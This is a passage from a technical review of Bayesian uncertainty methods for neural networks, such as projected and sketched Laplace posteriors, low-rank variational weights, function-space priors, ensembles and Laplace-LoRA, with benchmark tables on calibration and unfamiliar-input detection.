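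The table gives results for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images, and for a residual network on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Fashion accuracy | Fashion NLL | Fashion AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7% | 0.325 | 0.714 | 89.4% | 0.422 | 0.874 |
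| Projected | 89.7% | 0.325 | 0.861 | 89.4% | 0.422 | 0.881 |
| Loss-projected | 87.1% | 1.529 | 0.914 | 85.5% | 2.643 | 0.863 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.6% | 0.339 | 0.768 | 89.4% | 0.406 | 0.811 |
| SWAG | 89.8% | 0.327 | 0.685 | 86.5% | 0.445 | 0.798 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 85.5% | 0.922 | 0.726 | 87.2% | 0.465 | 0.836 |

The projected posterior's predictions on ordinary test images match the MAP network's to three decimals. Miani and colleagues attribute this to the guarantee of zero variance, but that guarantee covers only training images. The match suggests that the variance on test images was too small to affect the class probabilities. It also means that calibration did not improve. On CIFAR-10, both models have a mean confidence of 95.2%, about six percentage points above their accuracy.

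The gain is in detecting unfamiliar images. It is large on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 ranking images by their variance works only slightly better than ranking them by the MAP network's confidence.

The loss-projected posterior shows that preserving the training loss to first order isn't enough. Its negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 was 2.643, worse than the 2.30 of uniform guessing. It did better on ImageNet with a 28-million-weight Swin transformer, the largest network in the study. It lowered ECE from 0.136 to 0.107 there, but it also lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6% and raised the negative log-likelihood from 1.358 to 1.427.

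Miani and colleagues trained a network of four million weights on photographs of faces, leaving out three kinds of face, and tested whether it flagged those kinds as unfamiliar. The projected posterior scored 0.66 to 0.81, and linearised Laplace scored 0.64 to 0.80. Variance in the image of the GGN therefore contributes little to this kind of detection, at least in this network.

### A detection score without samples

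Detection needs only the variance at each input, and not actual samples of the weights. In the linearised network, the variance of the projected posterior is proportional to

|J(x)|² − |J(x)V|²

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x and the columns of V are the leading k eigenvectors of the GGN. The score is the squared length of the part of the Jacobian that those eigenvectors don't explain. Storing V takes k times as much memory as the network itself.

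Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, store compressed versions of the eigenvectors. A random matrix maps each vector to a much shorter one, called a sketch, and with high probability nearly preserves lengths and angles. Their algorithm runs the Lanczos iterations with only three full-length vectors in memory, sketches each new vector, and makes the sketches orthogonal at the end. They prove that this gives nearly the same score as the full eigenvectors. The sketch size needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of weights.

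The methods compared could each store three times as many numbers as the network has weights, so ordinary low-rank Laplace could keep only about three eigenvectors. The table gives AUROC.

| Network and task | Weights | Sketched score | Low-rank linearised Laplace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits against clothing | 15,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Clothing against MNIST digits | 40,000 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
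| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Faces against held-out kinds of face | 4 million | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

On ImageNet, with a transformer of 200 million weights, the score averaged 0.62 over eight held-out classes, compared with 0.56 for low-rank Laplace. These comparisons show that keeping more eigenvectors in limited memory helps, but not that the score beats Laplace in general. In the smallest network, the score did worse than chance, and was mostly lower for unfamiliar images than for ordinary ones. This is probably because the Jacobian was shorter for the unfamiliar images, and with few eigenvectors its length dominates the score. The sketch also can't produce samples of the weights, so it can't improve the predictions.

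### Two halves of the same variance

Active subspaces keep variance in directions where the data constrain the weights, and the projected posterior keeps it in directions where they don't, yet both can avoid underfitting. Active subspaces allow only short steps, because the data tightly constrain the steep directions, so these steps do little harm to the fit even in the original network. The projected posterior allows long steps, but they lie in the kernel, so they don't change the linearised network's training outputs.

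The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows what each choice leaves out. As in the section on variational Gaussians, the prior precision is 1 and the data are 100 observations at (1, 1) with noise variance 1. The GGN has eigenvalues 200 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The table uses the ordinary posterior scaling.

| Input | Exact variance | Active subspace, one direction | Projected posterior | Subnetwork with w₁ only |
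|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.00995 | 0.00995 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5025 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.0099 |

The variances from the active subspace and the projected posterior add up to the exact variance. The active subspace captures the uncertainty that noise leaves about well-observed features. It omits uncertainty about features that never varied in the data, so its variance at (1, −1) would be unjustifiably small. The projected posterior captures only the uncertainty that would remain if the measurements were perfect, which makes it useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs but unsuitable for error bars on noisy data. Neither restriction makes it safe to use a Gaussian with its full variance in the original network.

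### Low-rank weight matrices

A variational method can restrict the weights instead of the covariance. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each m-by-n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B each have r columns, and fit independent Gaussians to the entries of A and B. This takes 2r(m + n) numbers instead of 2mn.

The entries of W are then dependent. Two entries in the same row share factors from A, and two in the same column share factors from B, so their errors can be correlated. Entries that share neither a row nor a column stay uncorrelated. The distribution of W isn't Gaussian, because each entry is a sum of products. It is called singular because all its probability lies on matrices of rank r or less. This sense of "singular" is unrelated to Watanabe's singular models.

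The factorisation also changes the model, because the prior covers only low-rank matrices. It introduces new symmetries too, since multiplying a column of A by a positive number and dividing the corresponding column of B by it leaves W unchanged. Independent Gaussians over A and B therefore have the same problem as in the model f(x) = abx. A good result would show that the new model predicts well, not that a Gaussian fits the old posterior.

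Toure and Stephens compared the method with ordinary mean-field inference and an ensemble of five networks on two tasks. The first was to predict deaths in intensive care from 44 clinical measurements, with newborn patients as the unfamiliar data. The second was to classify film reviews using a four-layer transformer, with news articles as the unfamiliar data.

| Method | Intensive care, NLL | Intensive care, AUROC for unfamiliar data | Reviews, accuracy | Reviews, NLL | Reviews, AUROC for unfamiliar data |
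|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 0.284 | – | 81.2% | 0.490 | – |
| Mean-field | 0.401 | 0.770 | 75.2% | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank mean-field | 0.433 | 0.802 | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.640 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.300 | 0.738 | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.657 |

On the reviews, the low-rank version recovers most of the accuracy that mean-field inference loses, with 1.5 million parameters instead of 19.8 million. This is consistent with redundant weights causing mean-field inference to underfit, as they do in Kurle and colleagues' linear model. But the low-rank version's negative log-likelihood is still worse than that of a single trained network on both tasks. The researchers also tuned the weight of the KL penalty, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the shape of the distribution alone.

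SWAG had almost the same accuracy on the reviews, 80.8%, and a negative log-likelihood of 0.556. It stored 208 million numbers, about 21 per weight.

### Priors on functions

The Laplace approximation's variance in flat directions comes from the prior on the weights, which few people would defend as a real belief. *FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) replaces this prior with a Gaussian process prior on the network's function, which can encode assumptions such as smoothness or periodicity.

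They train the network with a penalty on functions that are improbable under this prior. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so they evaluate the network at a set of context points C and compare its outputs there with the prior's mean and covariance. After training, they linearise the network and use the precision matrix

GGN + J(C)ᵀ K⁻¹ J(C)

where J(C) is the Jacobian at the context points and K is the prior covariance of the function values there. The second term replaces αI. It penalises a change of weights according to its effect on the function, not according to its length.

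A direction that rescales the weights without changing the function has zero precision in both terms, so the ordinary inverse would give it infinite variance. Cinquin and colleagues give such directions zero variance instead, which loses nothing in the linearised network because those directions can't affect its predictions. They also discard directions with very small precision until the output variance at the context points is no larger than the prior's, because numerical errors could otherwise make the variance extremely large.

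On Fashion-MNIST, the method had 90.9% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.255 per example, compared with 89.7% and −0.290 for linearised Laplace. Its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.018 against 0.014. A threshold on its uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from ordinary ones with 99.4% accuracy when the context points were images of Japanese characters. That accuracy fell to 79.7%, about the same as linearised Laplace, when the context points were random noise. Much of the detection performance therefore comes from showing the network other realistic images during training.

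The function prior helps most when it can encode real knowledge about the function. For carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, a prior with a yearly cycle gave a squared error of 8.9, against 28.3 for linearised Laplace with periodic input features. The method changes the training objective and the prior, and therefore the MAP estimate, so these gains don't measure how well a Gaussian fits the original weight posterior.

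### Several Gaussians and ensembles

All these restrictions keep one centre. A mixture of Laplace approximations fits a Gaussian at each of several separately trained networks and averages their predictions. Its predictive variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within components + variance of the components' means

A mixture of Gaussians adds the variance between the components' mean predictions to the variance within each component. If two equally weighted components predict 0 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 + 1, whereas a single Gaussian matching one component would give only the 0.25. A deep ensemble is the limit in which each component has no width, so it keeps only the variance between the mean predictions.

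The extra part is zero if the networks represent the same function. The two-weight network's posterior has one peak at positive weights and one at negative weights, and both give identical outputs. A mixture of the full-Hessian Laplace Gaussians at these peaks has a mean output of −24 for a target of 1, the same as either Gaussian alone. An ensemble of the two MAP networks has a mean output of 0.999, but its standard deviation is zero, whereas the exact value is 0.32.

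A mixture also can't repair components that underfit. For each training example, it averages the probabilities that its components assign to the correct label, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If weights sampled from each Laplace Gaussian fit the data badly, the components first need another repair, such as linearisation or a restriction to the last layer.

The mixture weights are also hard to choose. Bayes' theorem would weight each component by the posterior probability around its peak, which the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood approximates. If one component's log estimate is 10 higher than those of four others, it gets over 99.9% of the weight. The log estimates are large, so small relative errors in them can reduce the mixture to a single Gaussian. Equal weights are a practical way to avoid this, but they do not estimate the posterior.

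Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strongest uncertainty estimates to differences between modes, which they find only in methods that combine several versions of the full network. Likewise, in the HMC comparison, the deep ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than the mean-field Gaussian's were. In Toure and Stephens's experiments, an ensemble of five low-rank variational networks also had substantially better calibration and detection on the film reviews than a single one. Variance within components and variance between them can therefore be complementary when each component already fits.

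### Adapters for language models

Gaussians over all the weights of a large language model are rarely practical, so researchers usually restrict them to adapters, most often low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains only a low-rank correction BA to each pretrained weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, this means 65,536 trained weights instead of 16.8 million.

Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident. Laplace-LoRA fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights after fine-tuning and chooses the prior precision by maximising the marginal likelihood. Edeling and Coveney say its predictions are better calibrated and have a lower negative log-likelihood than those of the fine-tuned model alone. Variational versions fit Gaussians to the adapter weights during fine-tuning. Toure and Stephens list several Bayesian variants of LoRA from 2024 and note that all of them need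 a pretrained network.

The small number of random weights probably does not explain such success by itself. Fewer random directions make fewer contributions to the second-order misfit, but 64 adapters of the size above still have 4.2 million weights, about 15 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network on which sampled Laplace lost accuracy in Roy and colleagues' tests. Adapters also have curved valleys. For any invertible 8-by-8 matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the correction unchanged, which gives each adapter 64 exactly flat directions. Samples from a Gaussian that is wide in those directions could leave the valley, as they do in the two-weight network.

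Nor is a small number of random directions enough to keep a network working. Edeling and Coveney perturbed a recurrent language model with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. They counted how many of 10,000 generated strings described valid molecules:

| Random directions | Ordinary posterior scaling | Mean-loss scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,692 | 8,692 |
| 1 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
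| 2 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

A Gaussian over three random directions halved the number of valid molecules under the mean-loss scaling but did no harm under the ordinary scaling. The results differ because the mean-loss scaling makes the Gaussian wider. The curvature calculation used about 93,000 tokens, so for the same prior variance the standard deviation can be up to about 300 times as large. Under the ordinary scaling, the generated molecules also hardly differed from the original model's, so the Gaussian was harmless partly because it was so narrow.

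Better calibration from an adapter therefore has several possible causes. If the predictions are linearised, the flat directions can't harm the fit, however many there are. If the weights are sampled, a high prior precision may keep the samples near the fine-tuned weights, as it does in ordinary networks. Correcting overconfidence needs only a moderate fall in confidence, which many distributions over the weights could produce. The Gaussian also holds the pretrained weights fixed, so it can't represent uncertainty about what the model learned before fine-tuning. Testing whether a Gaussian fits an adapter's posterior would require running the original network with sampled adapter weights, without retuning the prior, and comparing its predictions with those of a long HMC run over the same adapter.
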